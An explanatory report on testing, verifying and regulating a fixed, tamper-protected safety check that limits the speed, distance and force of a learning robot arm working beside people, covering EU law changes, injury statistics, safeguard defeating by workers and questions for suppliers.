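Timing problems are easy to miss in a short test. A check that runs 250 times a second completes 7.2 million cycles in an eight-hour shift. Even if none of them is late, the true average could be as high as three late cycles per shift, because a system with that average would still have no late cycles in about one shift in twenty. A single late cycle does no harm when the watchdog waits for three. Runs of late cycles usually come from heavy load rather than chance, so testers learn more from an hour under the worst load than from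 a week of ordinary work.

The extreme commands should include NaN ("not a number"), which computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. In standard floating-point arithmetic, the comparisons "NaN is greater than 250" and "NaN is at most 250" are both false. A check that rejects speeds greater than 250 therefore lets NaN through, while a check that accepts only speeds of at most 250 blocks it. The check also has to ignore the sign, because a speed of −2,500 is at most 250 and would otherwise pass.

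A dead sensor is easier to detect than a frozen one, which keeps sending its last reading. That reading can resemble the signal from a person standing still. The tester can simulate a frozen scanner by recording its signal while the floor is empty, then playing it back while rolling a dummy towards the arm on a trolley.

Fault injection estimates the percentage of dangerous faults that a design detects, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a single-channel design has to detect 90% of dangerous faults. If it detects 92 out of 100, the true share could plausibly be from 85% to 96%. If it detects 920 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 90% to 94%. The faults also need to be weighted by how often they occur in service, because a design that catches 900 rare faults and misses one common one may still be dangerous.

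Stopping distance is easier to establish because each stop gives a measurement, not just a pass or a fail. Thirty passes in a row show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one stop in ten would fail. But if the thirty distances average 240 mm, with a standard deviation of about 2 mm and no upward trend, a stored distance of 250 mm is five standard deviations above the average.

The force gauge contains a spring and a pad that imitate the stiffness of a body part. The tester should drive the arm at the highest speed the check permits, not the current policy's usual speed, which may change overnight. A failed test can show which assumption was wrong. In the earlier example, an arm moving at 0.13 m/s should press a trapped hand with just under 140 N. If the gauge reads 190 N, the arm's effective mass is about 28 kg rather than the assumed 15 kg, and the speed limit for that spot has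 to fall to just under 0.1 m/s.

### Three million hours without a failure

None of these tests can establish how rarely the safety function fails. Performance level d, which most arms need, means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To show at 95% confidence that λ is below one in a million, the test has to be so long that an arm with exactly that rate would get through it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives

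T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours

That is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or about three and a half years for a hundred. If one dangerous failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. A week of testing without a failure rules out very little, because an arm that failed every 56 hours on average would still have a 5% chance of getting through the week without one.

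A large manufacturer could collect test hours from its customers' robots, since ten thousand identical arms in constant use would accumulate 3 million hours in less than two weeks. This is useful evidence about parts that fail visibly, but a failed check may stay hidden. If the check stops comparing speeds and the policy never exceeds the limit, the arm works normally and the manufacturer counts those hours as free of failures. The manufacturer also has to restart the count for any part that an update changes, and a fleet of new arms provides no evidence about fifteen-year-old arms.

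Changing the policy need not restart the count of hours, though. Hours under the old and new policies both count as evidence about the hardware, as long as the check and its hardware stay the same and regular tests confirm that the check still works.

### What calculation and proof add

Engineers calculate the failure rate from the parts instead. They list the ways each component can fail, look up how often each failure occurs, and work out which ones the automatic tests would catch. A single channel with a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years fails dangerously about 1.84 times per million hours. If its tests catch 90% of those failures in time, the rate falls to 0.184 per million hours. The full calculation in ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines performance levels, gives a higher figure because the test circuit can fail too.

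For two channels, the result depends heavily on what they share. Suppose each has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, and a technician tests both once a year. The rate at which both fail independently between tests is roughly

λ²T = (10⁻⁶)² × 8,760 ≈ 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

If 2% of failures affect both channels at once, for example through a shared power supply, they add 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, more than twice the rate from both channels failing independently. Independent power supplies may therefore improve safety more than better processors.

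These calculations cover components that break at random, but not programming mistakes, which the same inputs trigger every time. For a small check, a mathematical proof can rule out many such mistakes. For example, the rule for stopping before a virtual wall accepts a command only if v·dt + v²/(2a) ≤ d. The proof must show that the arm can always still stop in time, meaning v²/(2a) ≤ d.

- If the check accepts a command, the arm travels at most v·dt during the cycle. At least d − v·dt remains, and the check has just confirmed that this is enough to stop from speed v.
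- If the check rejects a command, the arm brakes. Whatever distance it covers in that cycle also comes off the braking distance it still needs, so the arm can still stop in time.

An arm at rest has the property and every cycle preserves it, so the property holds for any sequence of commands, including those from a policy that nobody has trained yet. Tests could not show this, because they can cover only some of the possible sequences.

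Writing out the proof also shows that its first step assumes the arm never moves faster than v, the speed the policy proposes, during the cycle. But the arm may already be moving faster. Suppose it is 0.12 m from the wall, moving at 0.88 m/s, and the policy proposes 0.1 m/s. The check accepts the command because 0.1 m/s is a safe speed at that distance. If the motor controller then slows the arm gently, at 1 m/s², the check keeps accepting the same command until the last 2 mm, and the arm crosses the wall at about 0.73 m/s. Using the higher of the proposed and measured speeds in the check fixes this.

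Code can contain mistakes even when the formula it implements is correct. Suppose a programmer stores the speed in millimetres per second and squares it in a 16-bit variable, which can't hold numbers above 65,535. At 250 mm/s the square is 62,500 and the program works. At 256 mm/s the square is 65,536, which wraps round to zero, so the program calculates a braking distance of zero. A tester who tries only 250 mm/s would miss the mistake.

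A computer can test a rule this small on every combination of inputs. Speeds up to 2,000 mm/s and distances up to 2,000 mm make about 4 million combinations, which take seconds at most to test. Six joints with a thousand positions each make 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take 32 years at a billion per second, so a check on the whole arm needs proof tools that cover all the values at once. Proving something comparable about a large learned policy is far harder, which is a strong reason to keep the check small and separate from the policy.

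The proof assumes that the braking deceleration and the sensor readings are correct, so the stopping-distance and sensor tests are still necessary. It also doesn't show that the stored limits are right.

### What European law requires from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers the whole bench as well as the arm. A firm that combines an arm, a gripper and a scanner into a working installation counts as a manufacturer, even if it builds the installation for its own use. Research machines for temporary use in laboratories are exempt, including many of the learning robots in published experiments.

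The most relevant safety requirement for fixed limits is in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". That covers hazardous changes made by an overnight training run or by a production manager with the password. The requirement doesn't forbid harmless changes, such as a supervisor lowering the top speed, and it doesn't require an enclave or any other particular hardware.

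The same section has extra requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct it to keep it safe. A protected check can enforce the movement space with virtual walls. Keeping the machine to its task is harder, because a policy that throws a bracket into a bin may stay within every speed and force limit.

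Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires that connecting another device not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that matter for safety and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, and it must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. Signed limits, a protected log and attestation would meet much of this, but a plain checksum would help only against accidental changes.

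Section 1.2.1 also requires manufacturers to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems must also keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. The bench handles 1.44 million commands a shift, so 250 shifts a year could produce 360 million entries. At 32 bytes each, they would take up about 11.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card.

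Under Section 1.2.6, when the power supply or network connection fails, fluctuates or comes back, the machine must not start unexpectedly, change its parameters in an uncontrolled and hazardous way, or drop what it is holding. Protective devices must stay fully effective or trigger a stop. The fourth bench test should therefore include cutting the power while the arm holds a casting, and reading the limits again after the restart. A robot that returns to factory settings after a power cut could fail this requirement even without a software attack.

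### When an outside body must assess the machine

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves and declare that they comply. Annex I lists 25 exceptions. For the six categories in Part A, manufacturers must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. Two of the six concern machine learning. They cover safety components and built-in systems that have self-evolving behaviour and perform safety functions.

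Manufacturers may assess their own products in the 19 Part B categories if they follow EU-listed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Part B includes devices that detect people and logic units that perform safety functions, so a protected check sold as a separate unit would probably fall under it.

Neither part lists industrial robots as such. At the bench, the learned policy proposes motions and the fixed check keeps them safe. The policy therefore doesn't perform a safety function, and the integrator can assess the installation without a notified body. The integrator would need one if a neural network detected the worker and kept learning in use. It is less clear whether this also applies to a network that nobody retrains after delivery, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving".

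industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, objects that negotiators cut the categories subject to outside assessment from 25 to six. The six matches Part A, but the other 19 haven't escaped such assessment completely. They still need it when the manufacturer doesn't follow suitable harmonised standards.

### Why machinery left the AI Act's direct rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own requirements for high-risk systems, on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machines. In July 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in Section B. Instead, the European Commission must add the relevant AI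 requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the member states. These delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

The official reason is to avoid duplication. According to the amendment's preamble, the two laws "might lead to overlaps". The European Commission's May 2026 press release, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, also refers to "avoiding duplication between sectoral and AI rules". *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that, in principle, a manufacturer won't have to assess an AI component under one law and then the complete machine under the other.

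The Commission's original proposal didn't include this change. Its title, as given in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), names only the AI Act and an aviation law. The Machinery Regulation appears only in the title of the final act. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, described the change as one of industry's key proposals, which a letter from more than 50 associations had supported.

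Trade unions opposed the change. A statement by the European Trade Union Confederation, republished in EAKL's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), warned that AI safety components in industrial uses would no longer have to meet the AI Act's essential requirements. It called the change unnecessary because the Act already had ways to prevent duplication. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), by confederation leaders Ståhl and Romani, adds that nobody yet knows how fully the safeguards will carry over. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain.

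The point about duplication is persuasive. The same amendment lets the Commission waive individual AI Act requirements for Section A products where another law protects people equally well. Lawmakers could have relied on that power for machinery too.

The complaint about a gap until 2028 is weaker. The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other products to 2 August 2028, so if the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its requirements no later than those products do. Both sets of rules will still come a year later than originally planned. Ståhl and Romani also overstate when they write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, since section 1.2.1 already restricts what a learning machine may change. But the Regulation has no comparable rules on training data, which would matter for a network that detects people.

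Standards are of little help for now. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, and it concerned quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated that month.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation no longer counts, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. A policy used only to increase handovers per hour looks like the first kind, but whether it is depends partly on the check. If the check keeps the arm safe whatever the policy proposes, the integrator has a good argument that the policy's failure endangers nobody. But if the policy also controls when the gripper opens, it can drop a casting on someone's foot, and the argument fails unless a separate rule controls the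 gripper.

### Standards and laws still on the way

EN 50742, the planned European standard for protecting machines against corruption, covers the security requirements in sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, the final draft was in its last vote in early October 2026. Even after the standard is published, the EU must list it before following it creates a legal presumption of compliance. Some manufacturers will probably have to demonstrate compliance without that presumption when the regulation takes effect in January.

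The draft assigns each safety function a security level from 0, for isolated networks, to 3, where a serious attack is likely. Manufacturers can use the draft's own method or the existing IEC 62443 series. Either way, access to settings such as speed limits needs strong authentication, and the machine must enter a safe state if it detects altered safety data. The worked examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane. A learning robot would be a harder case than these because its software is supposed to change, so the integrator has to distinguish permitted changes from suspicious ones.

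The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's law on the security of products with digital parts. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those affecting products already sold, with a first warning within 24 hours. Its main design requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long customers can expect to use the product, normally at least five years. A robot arm may work for fifteen years, so a buyer should ask about the support period before signing the contract.

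Standards bodies are also working on AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts uses of AI by how closely they affect safety. At one end, the AI makes decisions within a safety function. Further away, it sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making the function act more often. At the far end, the AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the function. The bench's policy seems to belong in the middle group, even with perfect isolation, because a policy that keeps reaching the speed limit makes the check and the brakes act more often. The report gives only guidance, but ISO and IEC have been developing a more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

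The United States has no equivalent of the EU's declaration for machinery. The Association for Advancing Automation, an industry body, adopted the 2025 editions of ISO 10218 as the national standard ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, so the technical requirements for robots are largely the same in the US and the EU. The standard is voluntary, but contracts often require it. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no robot-specific regulation. It relies on general machine-safety rules and on employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and it can use industry standards as evidence that a hazard was recognised. An American integrator could therefore run the same seven tests, but would keep the results mainly for customers, insurers and possible inspections.

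### When retraining reopens approval

With fixed limits, the integrator can avoid a new assessment only if the original one covers everything the new policy can do. The safest way to ensure this is to assess every motion the check permits, rather than only those the first policy made.

| Change to the policy | Do the fixed limits cover it? | What the integrator should do |
|---|---|---|
| New weights; same parts, tool and layout | Yes, if the assessment covered every permitted motion | Record the version and run a short functional test |
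| More time spent at the speed limit | Yes, but the brakes may wear faster | Repeat the stopping-distance test sooner |
| New route past the steel fixture | Only if a virtual wall or the trapped-hand speed applies there | Otherwise reassess before use |
| Heavier part or longer gripper | Only if the protected table has a row for it | Approve a new row; repeat tests 6 and 7 |
| New way of gripping or releasing parts | Not by speed and distance limits alone | Reassess edges and drops; test the gripper rule |
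| Policy now detects people or reports the payload used to choose a limit | No, because it performs part of a safety function | Start a new assessment, probably with a notified body |
| Different task, such as drilling | No | Assess the new application from the beginning |

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine legally becomes its manufacturer, with all the duties that follow. A physical or digital change counts only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength.

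Overnight retraining that the manufacturer planned for does not meet the first condition. The manufacturer's risk assessment still has to include the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the robot's behaviour evolves, so announcing that the robot learns is not enough. An assessment based on fixed limits is far easier to write than one that tries to predict every future policy.

A policy can also make the bench more dangerous without reaching the legal threshold for a substantial modification. Suppose retraining gradually moves the handover point towards the worker's face. This change is unplanned and raises the risk, but if the integrator can correct it by redrawing an existing virtual wall, the bench needs no new protective device, so the change doesn't count as a substantial modification and the original declaration stays valid. The employer must still keep the equipment safe under workplace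 safety law, but would have to notice the change without a legal procedure to prompt it.

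## What people near the robot can and cannot rely on

The person who takes brackets from the arm will probably never read the risk assessment or the test records. The protected check offers that person only the assurance that the moving arm will not exceed its stated speed, come closer than its stated distance or press harder than its stated force. The check offers this assurance only if the enclave is intact, every command passes through the check, the readings are accurate and timely, the limits suit the tool and the load, and the brakes work.

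People near the robot can rely most on the speed guarantee, because it depends only on the machine. The distance guarantee also depends on the worker, since the formula assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. The force guarantee depends on the worker's body too, because engineers calculate it from assumed values for the mass and stiffness of a chest or a hand.

Each added condition also makes the guarantee easier to lose. The chance that at least one of the five fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

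P(at least one fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅

As an invented example, suppose each of the five conditions holds for 99.9% of working time. The guarantee could then be missing for up to 0.5% of that time, or 10 hours in a 2,000-hour working year. People won't necessarily get hurt in those hours, but during some of them the worker's only protection may be that the policy usually behaves safely.

### What the worker would notice

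Suppose an intruder breaks into the enclave and raises the speed limit near the worker from 250 to 2,500 mm/s. At full speed, the arm would cover the last 0.8 m to the worker's hand in about a third of a second, leaving hardly any time to pull away. The pendant may still show the limit as 250 mm/s. The bench's separate safety controller would stop the arm unless the intruder had changed that controller's settings too.

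If commands reach the motors by a route that bypasses the check, the arm can move when it should be still, perhaps while someone is adjusting the gripper by hand. This can happen even when the check is working perfectly, because those commands never pass through it.

False or late readings make the arm slow down too late. If a scanner reading is 0.2 seconds old, a person walking toward the arm at 1.6 m/s is 32 cm closer than the check calculates. The worker sees only that the arm comes nearer than usual before it reacts.

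Brakes often show signs of wear before they fail. An arm that used to stop within 15 cm starts to need 18, then 20. Someone who stands beside it every day may notice this before the next scheduled test, so it's worth giving them a simple way to report it.

People near the arm get no warning when a safety limit doesn't suit the load. The arm follows its usual path at its usual speed, and the mismatch becomes apparent only when the arm hits someone.

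### An intact limit for the wrong load

Suppose the integrator set a chest-contact limit of 0.54 m/s for an effective robot mass of 15 kg, which includes a 3 kg bracket. One afternoon the arm picks up a 13 kg casting, and the stored payload stays at 3 kg. The effective mass is now 25 kg. By the contact formula, peak force grows with the square root of the combined mass of robot and chest, which rises from 10.9 to 15.4 kg:

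280 N × √(15.4 / 10.9) ≈ 333 N

That is 19% over the limit. To get back to 280 N, the arm would have to slow to 0.45 m/s.

Nobody has tampered with the settings, so their signature is valid and attestation returns the approved values. The log shows no corrections because the arm never went faster than 0.54 m/s. A force sensor would reveal the problem too late, because in the same collision model the force passes 280 N about 25 milliseconds after contact and peaks 14 milliseconds later. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* reports that stopping after contact is detected is generally too slow to reduce this first peak much, and mainly helps with the sustained pressure that follows.

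The extra 10 kg raises the peak force on a free hand by less than 1%, because the hand is so light, but raises it by 29% on a hand trapped against the bench. An integrator who tested only with a free-moving dummy hand would wrongly conclude that the extra mass was harmless.

Only a measurement of the load closes this gap, such as the protected estimate from motor torque, which doesn't rely on the policy.

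### Injuries that a motion limit doesn't address

Many injuries around robots have little to do with how fast the robot moves. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched a state insurance database by keyword. Three reviewers read each of 2,399 short accident descriptions and agreed that 1,076 involved robots. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 57.9% of these claims, overexertion for 20.6%, falls and slips for 10.6%, and harmful substances or environments for 8.6%. In at least 202 claims, nearly a fifth, the robot had no power at the time.

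Even the contact injuries include 165 in which the worker struck against something, such as a part or a machine. A speed limit can do little to protect a worker who stands up and hits a stationary arm.

A robot that trains to raise the number of handovers per hour can overexert the worker. Suresh and colleagues count the strain of loading and unloading parts during routine work with a robot as overexertion. If the policy shortens the interval between handovers of 3 kg brackets from 20 seconds to 15, the worker lifts 480 more brackets in an eight-hour shift, or about 1.4 tonnes more. The arm can do this without exceeding its speed limit near a hand. This harm can be turned into a limit, though, because the check can count handovers and cap them.

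| Harm | Limit that would help | Other safeguards needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp tool or edge | Much lower speed wherever the tool could trap someone | Sheath, guard or blunter tool |
| Hot tool or part | Larger separation distance until a sensor confirms that it has cooled | Insulation; a marked place for cooling |
| Dropped part | Cap on carrying height; gripper locked until a sensor confirms the worker's grip | Gripper that stays shut without power; safety shoes |
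| Wrong chemical | None on motion | Coded containers; connectors that fit only one tank; ventilation |
| Trapping someone by stopping | Cap on how long contact may last before the arm backs off | Release that the trapped person can reach |
| Stress from unpredictable movement | Caps on acceleration and noise; a fixed approach zone | Notice of each new policy; a way to object |
| Strain from the pace of work | Cap on handovers per hour | Job rotation; lighter parts |

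A limit set for one kind of contact can't automatically be applied to another, as tests with sharp tools show. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests by the German Aerospace Center in which a lightweight arm drove tools such as screwdrivers and knives into animal tissue and artificial skin. With collision detection off, the tools penetrated deeply. *A General Safety Framework* cites a study in which the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage from sharp or edged objects when the body part was trapped. When the body part could move away, serious skin injuries began only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher. For a bracket with a thin edge, keeping the worker's hand away from hard surfaces may therefore protect the worker more than slowing the robot further.

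Heat can injure a worker without any movement. *Filtering Touch* (Barker and Jewitt, 2021) describes a British glass factory where a cobot oils one side of the hot bottle moulds while a worker oils the other by hand. One worker explained that a jammed oiling stick can burst into flames. The cobot improves safety by taking over up to half of this dangerous job, but its speed limit cannot protect the person doing the other half from burns.

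A robot arm can pass a motion check while pouring the wrong chemical into a tank, as long as it moves slowly, smoothly and well clear of everyone, so someone has to check the container. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots driven by learned models, makes the general point that dependable control can't establish whether the task itself is appropriate.

By contrast, when the arm traps a worker by stopping, the problem is one of motion, and backing off is a suitable fallback. The worker still needs a mechanical release in case the arm has lost power.

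### How often cobots injure people

Nobody can give a reliable injury rate for cobots. Suresh and colleagues coded 75.7% of the Ohio claims as collaborative, but this is not a count of cobot injuries. Reviewers judged the claims from descriptions one to three sentences long, and the category included work that conventional robots also do, such as welding and material handling. The records start in 2001, several years before modern cobots were on general sale. The number of claims fell by 51% over the period, and they suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. They could not calculate rates because they had no reliable employee counts.

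Other records have similar gaps. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots, which mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Such reports inevitably include many amputations, because these are among the few injuries that employers must report. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 injuries to operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, also without counting cobots separately.

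*Improvements in Robot Application Safety*, by the manufacturer Universal Robots, uses German insurance data and estimates of the number of robots in use. It puts the 2020 rate at roughly one accident causing at least three days' absence for every 2,300 robots. That is low, but the rate is based on all industrial robots, including those behind fences. A worker beside an unfenced arm needs to know the accident rate per hour spent within its reach.

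According to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, there is no standard code for robot injuries, and injury databases lack details of how the injuries happened. None of these databases records whether a learned policy was controlling the robot. A plant that installs such a robot will therefore learn more from its own record of injuries and near misses than from any published rate.

### Getting used to the arm

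People relax around robots quickly. In *More Than a Feeling*, 28 participants let a robot approach until they wanted it to stop, which was at 0.35 m on average the first time and 0.19 m the second. The distance wasn't significantly related to how much they trusted the robot. Both averages are below the 0.46 m within which the arm must stand still in the earlier separation example, so a worker may soon feel comfortable at a distance where only the contact limits protect them.

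*The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) found that beginners hesitated less and moved more freely alongside a robot arm after about 30 minutes. Sharing less of the workspace made them more comfortable. The arm's speed had no significant effect, possibly because the arm moved slowly throughout. All the participants had a technical or scientific background, and none experienced a failure or a sudden change in how the arm moved.

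A worker who has spent a month beside a robot has learned when to reach in and when to wait. If the robot is retrained overnight, those habits are based on a policy it no longer runs. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reviews several studies in which familiarity raised people's sense of safety, but after retraining, a sense of safety based on how the robot used to move could put the worker in more danger.

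How safe people feel can also depend on what they believe about the machine. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), participants worked beside an arm that adapted to them and one that didn't. One participant felt safer with the adaptive arm because they knew it was "programmed to make me feel safer". Another said the non-adaptive arm was louder and sounded dangerous, which distracted them. These individual comments from a small study don't show how common such reactions are, but they suggest that a sign reading "protected by secure hardware" could make people less careful without making the arm any safer.

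Stress is a harm even if the robot never hits anyone. *Work health and safety risks and harms of cobots*, an Australian report from the Centre for Work Health and Safety, lists mental strain and lack of trust among the risks and finds that assessments have traditionally concentrated on physical ones. Demonstrating each new policy at the bench at the start of the shift, with everyone standing back, would take a few minutes and give people a chance to adjust.

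### Getting round the safeguard

DGUV also asked survey respondents for which tasks people most often defeat safeguards. 63.3% named troubleshooting and fault clearance, and just over half named setting up, with a similar share naming repair. All three require someone to get close to a machine and watch it move, and DGUV points out that manufacturers don't always provide a safe mode for this.

About a quarter of the respondents (25.7%) knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard at a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item on the survey, reports about 10,000 resulting injuries a year in Germany. It doesn't explain how the figure was calculated, so the figure is best read as a rough indication of scale.

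Managers' attitudes seem to matter. Where superiors tolerated the defeating of safeguards, at least in some circumstances, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. This doesn't prove that tolerance is the cause, because the same people supplied both answers and badly designed machines could increase both the defeating and the tolerance.

An enclave prevents people from editing a limit, but it doesn't remove their reasons for wanting to defeat it. If the arm makes 40 needless stops a shift and each takes 30 seconds to clear, the bench loses 20 minutes a shift. Somebody may then tilt the scanner so that it no longer covers where the worker stands. The enclave still protects the stored limit, but the measurement that limit depends on is gone. Reducing needless stops therefore improves safety as well as output, as does a slow mode that lets someone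 clear a jam with the safeguards on.

### Whether the policy's quality matters

Engineers disagree about how much a fixed check can achieve. Some hold that if the check is small and verified, safety does not depend on how good the learned software is. Nesti and colleagues, for example, treat AI components as "untrustworthy by definition" and rely on the monitor and fallback they tested on the pendulum and the rover for safety.

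*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a strongly verified safety monitor for robots that work with people. It is written in Lean, a language for writing both programs and computer-checked mathematical proofs about them. The monitor classifies the situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency, then lets the robot continue, slows it, or triggers a protective or emergency stop. The proofs show that the monitor never lets the robot continue at a risk level that forbids it, and always picks the mildest permitted response. They apply to the monitor's own code rather than to a separate model that might differ from it.

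In the payload example, this monitor could work exactly as proved and the worker could still be hit with a force of 333 N, because the monitor has no input for what the gripper is holding. It receives the distance, speed, contact force, presence of a person, emergency signal and operating mode. Rashid's proof does not cover how sensor readings are acquired, and whoever installs the monitor is responsible for choosing suitable thresholds. These are two of the five conditions in the guarantee.

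The monitor's ranking of responses also assumes that an emergency stop is acceptable at every risk level, and at the highest level it permits nothing else. Stopping is right when the arm is about to hit someone, but wrong when it has already pinned a person's hand. Proving that the program follows the ranking doesn't correct this problem.

The opposing view is that safety depends on circumstances a fixed limit can't capture. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that the same command can have different physical consequences in different states, so nobody can judge a command's safety from the command alone. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, had already argued that a robot that learns from demonstration must also behave as the people beside it instinctively expect. A handover at a safe speed can still go wrong if the gripper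 lets go half a second before the worker is ready.

*Development of an Enhanced Risk Assessment Model for Human–Robot Collaboration* similarly assesses psychology and workplace communication as well as the machine. It gives worker-related factors 44.9% of the total weight. That figure comes from a formal ranking of the factors by importance, so it doesn't mean that workers cause 44.9% of accidents.

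In simulated tests reported in *CarryOn* (2026), a policy trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations still broke a safety rule in 52.6% of episodes, which is a good reason not to rely on training alone. The paper also reports tests of a safety shield that checks the geometry of each movement. Compared with an earlier shield, it reduced violations from 42.0% to 17.2% of episodes with one policy and from 44.8% to 26.1% with another. The remaining risk therefore depended on the policy as well as the shield.

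This shield wasn't a verified check with worst-case margins, so its results are weaker evidence against fixed checks. The success rates are still a concern, because with the new shield the two policies completed their tasks without a violation in only 14.8% and 13.9% of episodes. A factory would soon get rid of such a robot or start loosening the shield. A poor policy can therefore reduce safety even when the check is flawless, because it makes the check a nuisance that people may loosen.

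A safety check can take more context into account, but each extra fact it uses needs a trustworthy sensor. *A General Safety Framework*, for example, predicts which contacts could trap someone. Its guarantee depends on measuring the person's position with a known maximum error and delay, which the experiments did with a motion-tracking system.

How far people near the robot can rely on fixed limits depends on whether the integrator can list every tool, load and task in advance. This is possible at a bench where the robot handles only three blunt, cool brackets. There, with a measured payload and a separate rule for the gripper, even a bad policy can do little harm beyond wasting time. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose robot that might pick up a kettle, a knife or a bottle of solvent, so a fixed limit covers only part of the danger.

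### No combined demonstration yet

No published system found by December 2026 combines an enclave that protects motion limits, a robot that keeps learning during use, and people working nearby.

| Work | Protection for the check | Learning | People nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan | TrustZone | None | None |
| *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* | TrustZone | None | None |
| Nesti and colleagues | Hypervisor partition | Policy trained beforehand | None |
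| Thumm and Althoff | No enclave | Learning throughout, in simulation | Recorded movements of a person |
| *A General Safety Framework* | No enclave | Designed to accept a learning program's commands | Real people in the arm's workspace |
| Kim and colleagues' motor-factory cobot | No enclave reported | Training finished before production | Production workers |

Companies are assembling similar parts. NVIDIA has launched Halos for Robotics, which puts AI computing and safety functions on one platform. The robot maker Agility is building it into the system that detects people around its humanoid, Digit. NXP's hardware for NVIDIA's platform includes a secure enclave. According to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Physical AI Full stack safety*, Agility will have Digit's safety software, AI components and security examined in NVIDIA's inspection lab before final certification by an outside body.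 These descriptions of products and plans include no results from a robot that kept learning beside people.

The gap matters because parts that work separately can interfere with each other. Retraining on the robot's own computer could slow the check by keeping the memory busy. A new policy could cause more stops, which could lead someone to move the scanner. Testing each part alone would not reveal that sequence. A sensible first trial would replace the person with a dummy and a force gauge, and let the policy retrain every night for several months. The team would record missed deadlines, corrections and changes in contact force. A later stage with trained volunteers could also record how often people tried to get round the check.

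### Questions to ask a supplier

The best time to ask is before anyone signs the contract. In DGUV's survey, 56.3% of respondents said that their companies considered the defeating of safeguards when buying machinery, and 22.6% said that theirs did not. A worker representative or site manager doesn't need to understand enclaves to ask the following:

1. What speed, distance and force do you guarantee here, and under which conditions? The answer should be in writing and apply to the heaviest part and the longest tool.
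2. Who can change a limit, and can that person do it alone? Ask to see the log entry that a change produces.
3. How does the safety system know what the gripper is holding? If the learned policy reports it, ask what happens when the report is wrong.
4. Which parts of the safety system use machine learning, and do any of them change after delivery? A person detector that retrains itself needs far more scrutiny than a policy behind a fixed check.
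5. If the arm stops while pressing on someone's hand, how does that person get free? Ask for a demonstration with a foam block, with the power off and nobody else helping.
6. How does someone clear a jam without switching off a safeguard? If the fitter's own method is to bypass it, the staff will copy the fitter.
7. How many needless stops per shift do your other customers have? If the supplier doesn't know, make payment depend on a trial at the site.
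8. Which dangers have you left to us? Heat, edges, chemicals, dropped parts and repetitive lifting should each have a named safeguard and someone responsible for it.
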